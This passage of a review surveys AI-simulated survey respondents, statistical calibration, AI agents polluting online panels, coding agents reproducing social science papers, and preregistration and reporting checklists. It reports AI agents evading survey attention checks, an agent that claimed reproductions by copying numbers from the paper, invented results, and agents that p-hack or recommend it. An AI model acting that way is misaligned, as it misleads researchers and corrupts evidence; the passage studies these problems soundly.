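In an experiment, the researcher needs to correct the average for each condition before subtracting one from the other. In their software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) recommend simulating every case under both conditions if the budget allows. This doubles the number of model calls but usually makes the estimated effect more precise.

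### How many people a simulation is worth

The simple correction can make an estimate worse. If a model is poor at telling people apart, the difference between its two averages (35% and 34% in the example) is mostly noise, and the correction adds that noise to the result. Researchers can limit the damage by giving the simulation a weight, λ:

weighted average = average human answer − λ × (average simulated answer for the n people − average simulated answer for the N new cases)

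With λ = 0, the researcher ignores the simulation, and with λ = 1 this is the same as the simple correction. The best weight is the one that minimises the variance, which measures how much the estimate would change from sample to sample. If H and S are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and r is the correlation between them across people, then:

variance = H²/n − 2λrHS/n + λ²S² × (1/n + 1/N)

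This is smallest when λ = (rH/S) × N/(n + N). Putting that weight back into the formula gives:

smallest variance = (H²/n) × (1 − r²N/(n + N))

The first part, H²/n, is the variance from the human sample alone. Dividing n by the second part therefore gives the number of people a human-only sample would need to match the variance of the combined data. With 500 people, 10,000 simulated cases and r = 0.5, the second part is 0.762, and 500 / 0.762 is about 656.

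| Correlation between human and simulated answers | People the data are worth with the best weight | With λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 520 | 303 |
| 0.3 | 547 | 345 |
| 0.5 | 656 | 476 |
| 0.7 | 938 | 769 |
| 0.9 | 2,188 | 2,000 |

The last column assumes that simulated answers vary as much as human ones. At a correlation of 0.2, the simple correction would then lose as much precision as discarding about two-fifths of the human sample.

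Adding even an unlimited number of simulated cases would raise the total only from 656 to 667 people at r = 0.5, and from 520 to 521 at r = 0.2. The correlation matters much more, and it was only about 0.2 for Peng and colleagues' digital twins.

Van Loon and Kanopka use example prices of $5 for a human response and one cent for a simulated one, so simulating the 500 people and the 10,000 new cases costs $105. With a correlation of 0.2, the simulated responses are worth about 20 extra people, whom the researcher could have recruited for about $100. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 156 extra people, who would have cost $780.

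Their guide also calculates the best way to spend $5,000, which is on 970 people and 7,500 simulated cases. This combination is as precise as using about 1,900 people alone. The gain is large, but it comes from invented data in which the correlations were about 0.64 and 0.77, and even then 97% of the budget went on people.

### The gains so far

In practice, the gains have been modest. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) combined human decisions about moral dilemmas with a model's predictions. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions made the data worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. The formula above would give that gain at a correlation of about 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues applied a similar method to two large social surveys and, with 100 human responses as the benchmark, gained up to 14%.

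Better models could raise these figures, but people's answers are noisy, which limits how well any model can predict them, as Hullman points out in a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*. She expects larger gains when models label text, because human coders usually agree with each other more than survey respondents do.

A gain of 13% is far too small to replace the human sample, but it is still worthwhile if recruiting people is expensive and the simulation costs almost nothing. It is most useful in studies with small effects or many conditions, where researchers can rarely afford enough participants.

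### What the correction cannot fix

If a study needs a few hundred people to estimate the model's errors reliably, those people may be enough to answer the research question without a simulation. Cummins raised the same doubt about using human data to choose a configuration. Calibration makes that choice less risky, because a poor configuration mainly reduces precision instead of biasing the result. But with very few people, the estimate of the model's errors can be far off. The method's guarantees hold for large samples, and no method can ensure that a particular sample will give the right answer.

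The human sample must also come from the population that the study is about. Suppose 45% of adults support a policy and a model estimates 50%. A researcher checks the model against a sample of students, whose support it overestimates by 15 points. Subtracting those 15 points gives a corrected figure of 35% for adults, which is further from the truth than the original estimate.

This condition is easier to meet with documents than with people. A researcher who has 10,000 documents can draw 100 at random for experts to label, and Egami and colleagues' method also works if some documents are more likely to be chosen, provided the researcher knows the probabilities. Nobody knows the probability that a particular adult will join an online panel. Guerdan and colleagues have developed a correction for unrepresentative samples, but it requires a good model of either who took part or how people answer.

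Calibration also gives researchers new choices. Van Loon and Kanopka's software offers seven ways to estimate an effect. In the guide's invented data, where the true effect is 0.3, these methods gave estimates from 0.15 to 0.50, and only some were statistically significant. Trying all seven and reporting the most convenient result would be a familiar use of researcher degrees of freedom, so it makes sense to preregister the method.

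### AI answers in the human sample

These corrections assume that the human data comes from people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that filled in online surveys as an invented person and passed nearly all the standard attention checks. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it. Careless human respondents mostly add noise, but an agent like this could produce a false effect.

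If such agents joined the human sample, the correction would remove only part of the model's error. In the welfare example, the model's figure is 34% and the corrected figure is 19%. If 10% of the supposed people were agents that answered like the simulation, the corrected figure would be 20.5%, and if 40% were, it would be 25%. The confidence interval would not reveal the problem. The simulation would also look more accurate than it is, because the researcher would partly be comparing one language model with another.

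Westwood showed that this could happen but did not show how often it does. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that monitors its members over time. They also distinguish autonomous agents from people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is useful because the two problems need different evidence.

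The best evidence on AI agents answering surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and discarded the tests that many of these people failed. They then ran the five best tests on seven platforms. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, about 20% on Qualtrics and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate.

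Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text, so these figures are not exact counts of agents. But the flagged responses did affect the average rating of how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, which was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed those responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

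A study funded by Prolific found a similar pattern. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% on Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the detection tool, which Prolific owns.

Chatbot use also seems to be rare on Prolific overall. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their Prolific records. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. The true figure could be higher, since most of the workers also used other AI services. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other closed answers, which Prolific's detector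 doesn't cover.

Rates can be much higher for particular tasks. In a Prolific pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question, though this doesn't prove they used AI.

Surveys that anyone can join through a public link are especially vulnerable to AI-generated responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey for which the researchers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

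Removing suspect responses usually helps, but *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that no single method does so reliably. A researcher who needs a human benchmark should choose a platform that verifies its members and use several detection tests, preferably ones already tried on people surveyed in person. These precautions will make human data more expensive, which makes simulation more tempting and its errors harder to measure.

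### Where uncorrected simulations are useful

Researchers don't need to correct a simulation if they only use it to decide what to test on people. They can simulate answers to a draft questionnaire to find confusing instructions, faulty attention checks or questions in the wrong order. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* accepts simulated answers for early screening of test questions, but not for estimating how common a condition is or where to set a diagnostic cut-off.

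Simulations can also narrow a list of ideas. Suppose 10 of 100 possible messages would persuade people. If a simulation picks 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90, the researcher has 26 messages to test, and almost a third of them work. Statistical significance is a poor way to choose messages, however, since Cui and colleagues' models often produced significant effects where people showed none.

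Ranking the messages and testing the top few is more promising, since models are better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. They are still likely to make mistakes when effects are small. Hullman and colleagues cite four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues in which the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both mistakes were on smaller effects. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their simulated rankings alongside the human results, so that others can learn how far to trust such rankings in each field.

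Hullman and colleagues also propose using simulations to decide which published findings most need replicating. This seems riskier, because training leakage could make a model reproduce a famous but false result, and the finding would then get lower priority for replication when it should get higher priority.

A safer use is to have a model generate awkward datasets before a study begins, for example ones with unusual answers or strongly related variables, so the researcher can check whether the planned analysis still works. These data can expose a mistake in the plan even if they don't resemble real people's answers.

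## AI systems that analyse data and check published papers

AI analysts work with real data, so they don't have to imitate people, but they can still make mistakes or pick a convenient analysis. Many of the tests so far have used AI to check published work, which is slow and expensive for people to do. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study at ten leading economics journals.

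### Rerunning a paper's own code

In 2024, Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. Human-only teams worked without AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT (running GPT-4 or GPT-4o) however they liked. AI-led teams had to pass everything to ChatGPT without reading the paper, code or data themselves.

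| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The organisers had already reproduced the selected results with only small changes, such as updating file paths, so problems with the papers didn't cause the failures. Using ChatGPT as an assistant made no significant difference to the reproduction rate, but AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the results, such as merging datasets incorrectly) as human-only teams. People may read code less closely when a chatbot will summarise it for them, though the experiment didn't test this.

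The AI-led teams' 37% and the best agent's 36.6% in *REPRO-Bench* (2025) are similar figures from different tasks. The *REPRO-Bench* agent had to judge how reproducible each of 112 papers was on a four-level scale, so random guessing would score about 25%. The AI-led teams only had to reproduce the published numbers, and people uploaded files and ran code for them.

Both tests are now out of date. Newer coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can read files, install software, run code and fix errors without help. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, tested these two agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 questions about the results of 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% correctly, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every question right for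 78% of the papers, and Codex for 36%.

The 37% and 93% scores come from different tasks, so the rise doesn't measure progress. SocSci-Repro-Bench gave the agents code and data but not the paper, and a typical question asked for one number from a table. Apart from ten questions about missing data, the researchers included only results that had come out the same in three manual runs. The agents had to deal with missing software and with file paths that worked only on the original author's computer, and these problems caused many of Codex's failures. But they didn't have to look for mistakes in the code, so the benchmark can't show whether newer models have caught up with people at finding errors.

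Leakage from the training data probably doesn't explain the high score. Claude Code could fully identify only 11% of the papers from the anonymised files, and it did about as well on papers published after its training cutoff. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and Gilardi, 2026), a later version of the study, concludes that at least some coding agents can reliably carry out existing analyses.

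Claude Code showed a more serious weakness on the ten questions about missing data. When it had only the code and data, it correctly reported every time that it couldn't produce the result, but when it also had the paper, it did so only 63% of the time, because it tended to take the expected number from the text. A journal that gives an AI checker the finished paper could therefore receive a report of a reproduction that never took place.

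### Working from the written description

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, withholding the original code from the AI agents. A language model extracted the methods, without the results, from 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced. The agents received these descriptions, the original data and empty copies of the tables, and had to write the analysis code themselves. The researchers hid the results because agents in early trials had often copied them.

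The agents used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 or GLM-5, an open-weight model. Depending on the model and the software around it, 78% to 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as in the paper. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68%. With the best combination of model and software, more than 80% of coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval, but only about a fifth of the tables were almost exactly right. The figures for individual coefficients exclude the 18% or so, on average, that the agents failed to produce.

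The largest source of mismatches was missing information in the papers. One dataset coded political parties as numbers, but the paper didn't say which number meant Democrats. One agent assumed it was 100, when it was 200. Human readers would have had the same problem, so authors can use this kind of test to find what their methods section leaves out. Edmonds and Hales did the same kind of check by hand when they rebuilt an agent-based model from its description.

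Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, which tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper on immigration and support for social policy. The agents matched the published numbers when they had the original paper's code. When they had only a description of the methods, they almost never matched the numbers exactly, but Claude got both the direction and the significance right for 69% of the coefficients, and GPT did so for 78%.

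A single failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the task for 20 papers, the overall quality of each table was fairly stable, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs.

### New data and predictions

Replication is harder to automate because someone has to find or collect new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 claims that SCORE's researchers had already tried to replicate, 20 of them successfully. GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team for 30 of the 39 claims, or 77%. GPT-4o did so for 62% and GPT-5-mini for 49%, which is no better than chance.

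The agents first searched the web for suitable data, but before reaching these verdicts they received the data the human team had used, along with existing analysis code. In the 19 cases where the data were online, GPT-5 found everything it needed only three times. About half of the 39 claims came from experiments, for which people had recruited new participants. The 77% therefore mostly measures how well GPT-5 could rerun and interpret a replication that people had already designed.

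Predicting whether a finding will replicate takes fewer resources than testing it. SCORE tried three automated methods, and none consistently predicted the outcomes. Two sets of human forecasts were correct 76% and 78% of the time. The forecasters didn't have the new data, unlike GPT-5, whose rates were similar.

SCORE began in 2019, so we may learn little about current models from its automated methods. Researchers can't simply repeat the test with a newer model, because the outcomes are now public and could be in its training data. They would need to collect predictions for replications that nobody has finished yet.

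### One dataset, 150 AI analysts

When AI analysts produce new findings, there is no published number to compare them with, but researchers can at least check whether different runs agree. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and asked them to test six hypotheses. One hundred used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Claude Opus 4.6.

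Ninety agents found that daily trading volume had risen by about 6.1% a year, and sixty found that it had fallen by about 4.6% a year. The first group measured the dollar value of the shares traded, and the second measured the number of shares traded. Both answers can be right, because if a share's price rises by about 11% a year, people can trade fewer shares each year while the total value goes up. But someone who ran one agent and read its conclusion might not realise that there was another answer.

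The agents agreed much more closely when the question specified what to measure. For example, all 150 found that the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed. The Sonnet and Opus agents also tended to make different choices. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one statistic, while all the Opus agents chose another. Running one model a hundred times is therefore not equivalent to using a hundred independent analysts, and running a second model may reveal choices that would go unnoticed with only the first.

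Gao and Xiao then tried to reduce the spread in the agents' results. Written criticism from AI reviewers had almost no effect on the overall spread. Showing the agents the five highest-rated reports reduced it by 80% to 99% for some measures, largely because agents copied what they saw. This agreement is little reason for confidence, because the agents would also have converged on a poor measure if the top reports had used it.

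The new agents are not necessarily more uniform than people. Alizadeh and colleagues compared 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex with human teams who had studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. The estimates were broadly similar, and the most common result in all three groups was no clear effect.

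### Finding the desired result

AI analysts don't seem to search for significant results by default. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) cites two earlier experiments in which ordinary instructions shifted estimates only modestly, although researchers could get inflated estimates by explicitly prompting for them.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran almost 5,000 analyses with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. Telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a fairly small effect on its conclusions, but encouraging it to look for support had a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones. An AI auditor had already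 rejected about a third of all runs for faults such as invented results, so the remaining analyses were not obviously bad.

Miao and colleagues showed that a stated belief alone can shift an agent's results if the agent can try more analyses. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opposing views on four disputed questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told all of them to be rigorous. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. After the first round, agents with opposing beliefs had nearly the same results. The gap grew with each round as they tried different models, and grew again when they chose which one to report.

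One of the questions, which human teams had studied with the same data, was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The estimates of pro- and anti-immigration agents differed 72% as much as those of human researchers with the same views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration and attitudes were unrelated.

Alizadeh and colleagues studied the same immigration question with newer models and found that a stated belief did not change the estimates or conclusions. Likely reasons are the different models and the fact that their agents did not have to pick one result from 100. However, when they instructed the agents to favour results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code runs in which the agent declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%. The agents tended to leave out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion,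 but the estimates barely changed, so someone who reran the code would find nothing wrong with the numbers.

Peer review may not catch this sort of selection either. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of Miao and colleagues' 160 analyses. Human experts assessed a sample of 40, and for 78% of these, most of the experts found no major error. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, as a journal's readers would, but not the 99 others that the agent had tried and rejected.

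There is some evidence that the problem also occurs when people use AI at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps employees analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing data from days with unfavourable results. The team responsible for the agent now checks completed sessions for p-hacking that users request or the agent suggests.

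Running many analyses used to take a lot of an analyst's time. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Fourteen independent tests of effects that don't exist would cost less than $24 and, at the 5% significance level, have a 51% chance of producing at least one false positive.

Some projects, such as Autonomous Policy Evaluation (Project APE), now use AI agents to write entire empirical economics papers. Gao and Xiao, who mention the project, point out that one successful AI-written paper doesn't show whether another run or model would reach the same conclusion. Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science* discusses a trial with a better check. The political scientist Andy Hall used Claude Code to extend his paper on voting by mail in about an hour, then compared the result with an extension that another researcher had done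 by hand. Repeating the work by hand for every paper would remove most of the savings from using AI.

### Running the same analyst again

Gelman and Loken argued that a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done if the data had been different. This can't be tested on people, because they can't forget the data they have already seen, but *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that an AI agent can be reset and run again on altered versions of the data.

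A researcher could test an AI agent's finding by shuffling the data 100 times to remove any real effect and giving the agent each shuffled dataset with the original instructions. If the agent reported a significant effect in 30 of the shuffled datasets, a significant effect in the real data would be weak evidence. The 30% would reflect every choice the agent makes after seeing the data, including choices nobody thought to record. The test works only if the model is still available and the agent does not recognise a well-known dataset and recall its published result.

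Miao and colleagues propose a related measure, the m-value, which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. It is the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If 20 out of 1,000 plausible analyses gave such a result, the m-value would be 0.02. They used agents to generate alternative analyses for the immigration study conducted by human researchers, and 13.5% of the researchers' analyses had an m-value below 0.05. About 5% would have if the researchers had chosen at random from the same set of analyses.

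A low m-value doesn't prove that a researcher selected the result, because the researcher may have thought of a better analysis that the agents rarely try. Gao and Xiao found that none of their 150 agents used a way of measuring change that is common among human analysts, so agents can try a narrower range of analyses than experts would defend.

### Why a proof is easier to check

In mathematics, a computer can check an AI-generated result much more completely. If an AI system writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, mathematicians don't have to trust the system or follow its reasoning. They still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they wanted to prove.

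For an empirical finding, the closest equivalent is rerunning the code. A computer can confirm that the code produces the reported number from the dataset, but not that the respondents were real people, that the questions measured the right thing, or that the effect would appear in a new sample.

The history of the search also matters for a data analysis, though not for a proof. A proof is valid however many failed arguments an AI system tried first. But if an AI analyst runs a thousand regressions and reports the only significant one, the other 999 are a good reason to doubt it.

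The history of a search can also show who made a discovery. Suppose a company announces that its AI agents searched DNA databases and found a new kind of enzyme. Other biologists can examine the DNA sequences, but they can't tell from them how much of the discovery was the agents' own. If a person told the agents which genes to look at, the result shows what a biologist can do with AI agents, not what the agents can discover by themselves. If the agents had access to another laboratory's unpublished work on the same enzyme, the discovery may not be independent. To settle these questions, outsiders would need a dated record of the instructions, the material available to the agents, and each point at which a person chose what to pursue.

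## What an AI-simulated study must disclose to be checkable

A simulated study is easy to document, because every prompt and reply passes through a program that can save it. But until recently, social scientists had no agreed list of which details to publish. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, June 2026) proposes such a list, called GUIDE-LLM, for any behavioural or social research in which a language model plays a substantial part.

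### The items in GUIDE-LLM

A core team of ten researchers drafted 29 possible items. The team included Barrie and Spirling, who had found commercial models a poor basis for replication, and Molly Crockett, who had warned about illusions of understanding. After 68 experts rated the draft, the team cut it to 22 items. A panel of 80 then voted on whether to include each one, and 14 got the required majority of more than two-thirds:

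- Scope (2 items): what the researchers used language models for, and how closely people supervised them.
- Model (5): the exact version and date of access, how the researchers reached it, settings such as temperature, any customisation, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.
- Prompts (2): the exact wording, and any system-wide instructions.
- Data (1): how the researchers handled personal or sensitive information.
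- Validation (2): whether people checked the output, and how the researchers cleaned or converted it.
- Code (1): whether they have shared the scripts that called the model.
- Interests (1): funding from AI companies and similar ties.

The other eight became optional. They cover the reasons for choosing the model, the reasons for the prompt design, comparison with other models or methods, training leakage, possible bias, conversation transcripts, ethical implications and computing resources.

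All 80 experts voted to include the exact model version. Transcripts got 53 votes, one too few for inclusion. Training leakage got 45 votes and comparison with other models got 39, so both were also rejected. Several experts told the team informally that they still considered the rejected items important, but had voted for those that apply to most studies.

The panel members also wrote the article, an overlap that Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge and that is common in this kind of consensus study. More than a dozen members declared jobs at technology companies or funding from them.

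### What a completed checklist can leave out

Cummins ran a simulation at four temperatures. A researcher who did the same but published only the best result could still fill in all 14 items of *GUIDE-LLM* truthfully, because it asks for the settings behind the published result. The form's explanatory notes also ask researchers to document how they refined a prompt and whether they did so in response to early output. They encourage researchers to name other models they tested, but don't ask for a specification curve.

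The item on human validation suits text labelling better than simulated respondents, because nobody can tell from a single simulated answer whether it is wrong. Checking simulated answers takes a human benchmark, which no item requires. A researcher can tick "no" or "not applicable" under human validation and still complete the checklist.

Training leakage also matters more for simulated respondents than for most other uses, but the researcher can leave that item blank too.

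These omissions are easier to defend because GUIDE-LLM has to cover so many kinds of study. A human benchmark would make little sense for a study that used a language model to transcribe interviews or write the text of an experimental message. Feuerriegel and colleagues describe the 14 items as a minimum and want field-specific checklists to add to them. The minimum is still useful, because completing the items on prompts properly would require researchers to fully specify their main request to the model, which no paper in Downes and colleagues' review of simulated societies did.

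A supplement for simulations could be short. I would make the items on leakage and model comparison compulsory, and add a human benchmark, the results of every configuration tried, and the number of replies the researcher discarded.

### Whether checklists change what researchers report

The best evidence on reporting checklists comes from animal and medical research, where they are much older. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a checklist called ARRIVE, which covers details of animal experiments, such as randomisation, sample size and housing. The journal *PLOS ONE* randomly divided 1,689 submitted manuscripts into two groups and asked authors in one group to complete the checklist, giving the page number for each item.

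The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and none in either group reported everything on the checklist. Reporting improved on only one of the checklist's 38 parts, animal husbandry, from 52.1% of manuscripts to 74.1%. The lack of improvement on nearly all the individual parts is harder to excuse than the lack of full compliance, which is a very strict test. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and manuscripts whose authors ignored two requests still went on to peer review.

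Reminding reviewers didn't help much either. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two randomised trials with medical journals. Reviewers in one group received an email listing ten important details that authors often leave out. Published reports of clinical trials included 69.3% of these details with the reminder and 66.6% without it. For published trial plans, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. The trials could have missed a small benefit, but probably not one larger than about eight percentage points.

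Stricter policies may work better. Hair and colleagues cite evidence that reporting improved at ten *Nature* journals, compared with similar journals, after the *Nature* journals made a checklist compulsory at the first revision. That was a different checklist and the journals weren't chosen at random, so this is weaker evidence than a trial. Still, authors probably take a form more seriously when the journal won't proceed without it.

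GUIDE-LLM currently resembles the *PLOS ONE* request more than the *Nature* rule. *How to use GUIDE-LLM*, the instructions on its website, recommends completing the form during the research and submitting it with the manuscript, but describes full reporting as an ideal and not a requirement. The website links to four papers with completed forms, and each shares at least one author with the checklist. The checklist's brevity may help adoption, since the experts repeatedly asked for less work and fewer boxes to tick. A journal could check a few items itself, for example by opening the deposited prompts and confirming that the code produces them.

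### Preregistering a simulation that may already have run

Preregistration works because researchers don't yet know the results. At van Loon and Kanopka's example prices, a study of 1,000 people would cost $5,000, so it is fairly believable that researchers haven't already run it. But 1,000 simulated respondents would cost only $10. A researcher could privately run 20 configurations for $200, register the best one and run it again the next day. The registration would predate the published data, even though the researcher already knew roughly what the data would show.

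*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) quotes Horton and two co-authors, who doubted that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, because a low price removes what used to be the main deterrent to trying every option. The same objection could apply to reviews of published studies, which researchers can also reanalyse as often as they like, yet registries for those reviews now have wide support.

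Vaccaro showed how much room researchers have to search for a result by simulating experiments on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

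Vaccaro's template therefore includes a pilot history, in which researchers state how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Researchers who plan to test several models or prompts must list them all in advance and report them all afterwards. They must also confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie about any of this. But as Gelman and Loken argued, much of the problem comes from people who don't realise that they are searching. Many of them would probably answer honestly if they had to state on a form how many prompts they had tried.

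### Waiting for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register a full configuration, then run it on the first suitable language model released afterwards. This method depends less on honesty because nobody outside the developer can try a model before its release. The registration must define "suitable" precisely enough for an outsider to apply the rule, or the researcher could skip an inconvenient model.

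Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two labelling tasks with known answers. In one, models checked 100 peer reviews from 2020 for AI-generated text, which presumably none contained. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a result as hacked if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the second day as lower in calories at least 53% of the time.

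A configuration that gave a false result on one model usually did not give one on the next. This was true in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own method, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had given a false result on the previous model did not give one on Grok.

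The threshold for the diaries was easy to reach by luck. Someone who flipped a coin for each of the 100 pairs would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. Of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, 24% crossed the threshold. Configurations that crossed it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, so searching through the old models gave almost no advantage. For the reviews, 12% of combinations crossed the threshold, and configurations that crossed it on one model did so on the next 26% of the time, so some of the advantage remained.

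Waiting for better models without registering anything would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one configuration, and a researcher free to try different configurations needs to find only one. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next model from any of the four companies.

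However, Thomas and colleagues tested only tasks with two possible labels, and simulating respondents raises other problems. If all current models exaggerate the gap between Democrats and Republicans, the next model probably will too, and its later training cutoff creates a new risk of leakage. Even if the method shows that the researcher didn't tune the configuration to the final model, people might not answer the same way.

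### Other evidence about how a result came about

Researchers can go further by registering the simulated results themselves before collecting answers from people. Because those answers don't exist yet, they can't have leaked into the training data, and even a researcher who tried hundreds of configurations couldn't have tuned them to match. A close match is good evidence that the configuration predicted this result. The registry has to make every prediction public, though, or a researcher could file several and reveal only the successful one. The method also requires the human study that the researcher may have hoped to avoid, and the match may not extend to other questions.

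Using existing human data is cheaper than collecting new data. If the researcher sets some aside and never looks at them, a good prediction shows that the simulation wasn't fitted to those answers. Outsiders have little reason to believe the researcher never looked if the researcher had the file all along, so it is better for someone else to keep the data and score the predictions once. If the data were public before the model's training cutoff, they may be in its training data even if the researcher never saw them. The held-out sample also has to be large enough, which it wasn't in Cummins's first study.

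A third party can rerun the simulation from the authors' description to check whether the description is complete and whether the published run was unusually lucky. A rerun doesn't show how many configurations the authors tried first. The third party would learn more by also choosing a few other reasonable prompts and models, as the independent analysts in SCORE's robustness study chose their own analyses.

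A log of every run would show how many configurations the researcher tried. If only one of 20 gave a significant effect, readers would know not to make much of it. But nobody can prove that a log is complete. An AI company's usage records might show that an account made more calls than the log contains, but they would miss any calls the researcher made from another account or on a downloaded model.

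These methods answer different questions, so a careful study would combine human data with a log or an independent run.

### What to deposit for 1,000 simulated respondents

Suppose researchers want to know whether people become less supportive of a flood barrier when they learn what it will cost each household. They simulate 1,000 adults, tell half of them the cost, and ask everyone to rate the barrier from 1 to 7. The average rating is 4.8 with the cost and 5.1 without it. The standard deviation is 0.8 in both groups, so the difference is highly significant. The researchers should deposit these files:

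1. The dated registration and pilot history. A stranger could check whether the paper uses the planned outcome and configuration.
2. The personas and the condition assigned to each. A stranger could check whether the two groups are similar, and whether the sample has 1,000 different personas or 100 that the researchers used ten times.
3. The prompt templates and the program that fills them in. A stranger could rebuild any of the 1,000 prompts, and might notice that the version with the cost also mentions a tax rise.
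4. The settings, including the dated model name, the service used and the dates of the calls. A stranger could repeat the run while the model is available, and check whether similar human studies came out before its training cutoff.
5. Every raw reply, including refusals and retries. If 60 personas refused to answer and 50 of those had seen the cost, a stranger would find that dropping them had made the groups hard to compare.
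6. The code for cleaning and analysing the replies. A stranger could reproduce the 4.8 and 5.1, then try other reasonable analyses.
7. The results of all earlier runs. A stranger could draw a specification curve and see whether the effect depends on one configuration.
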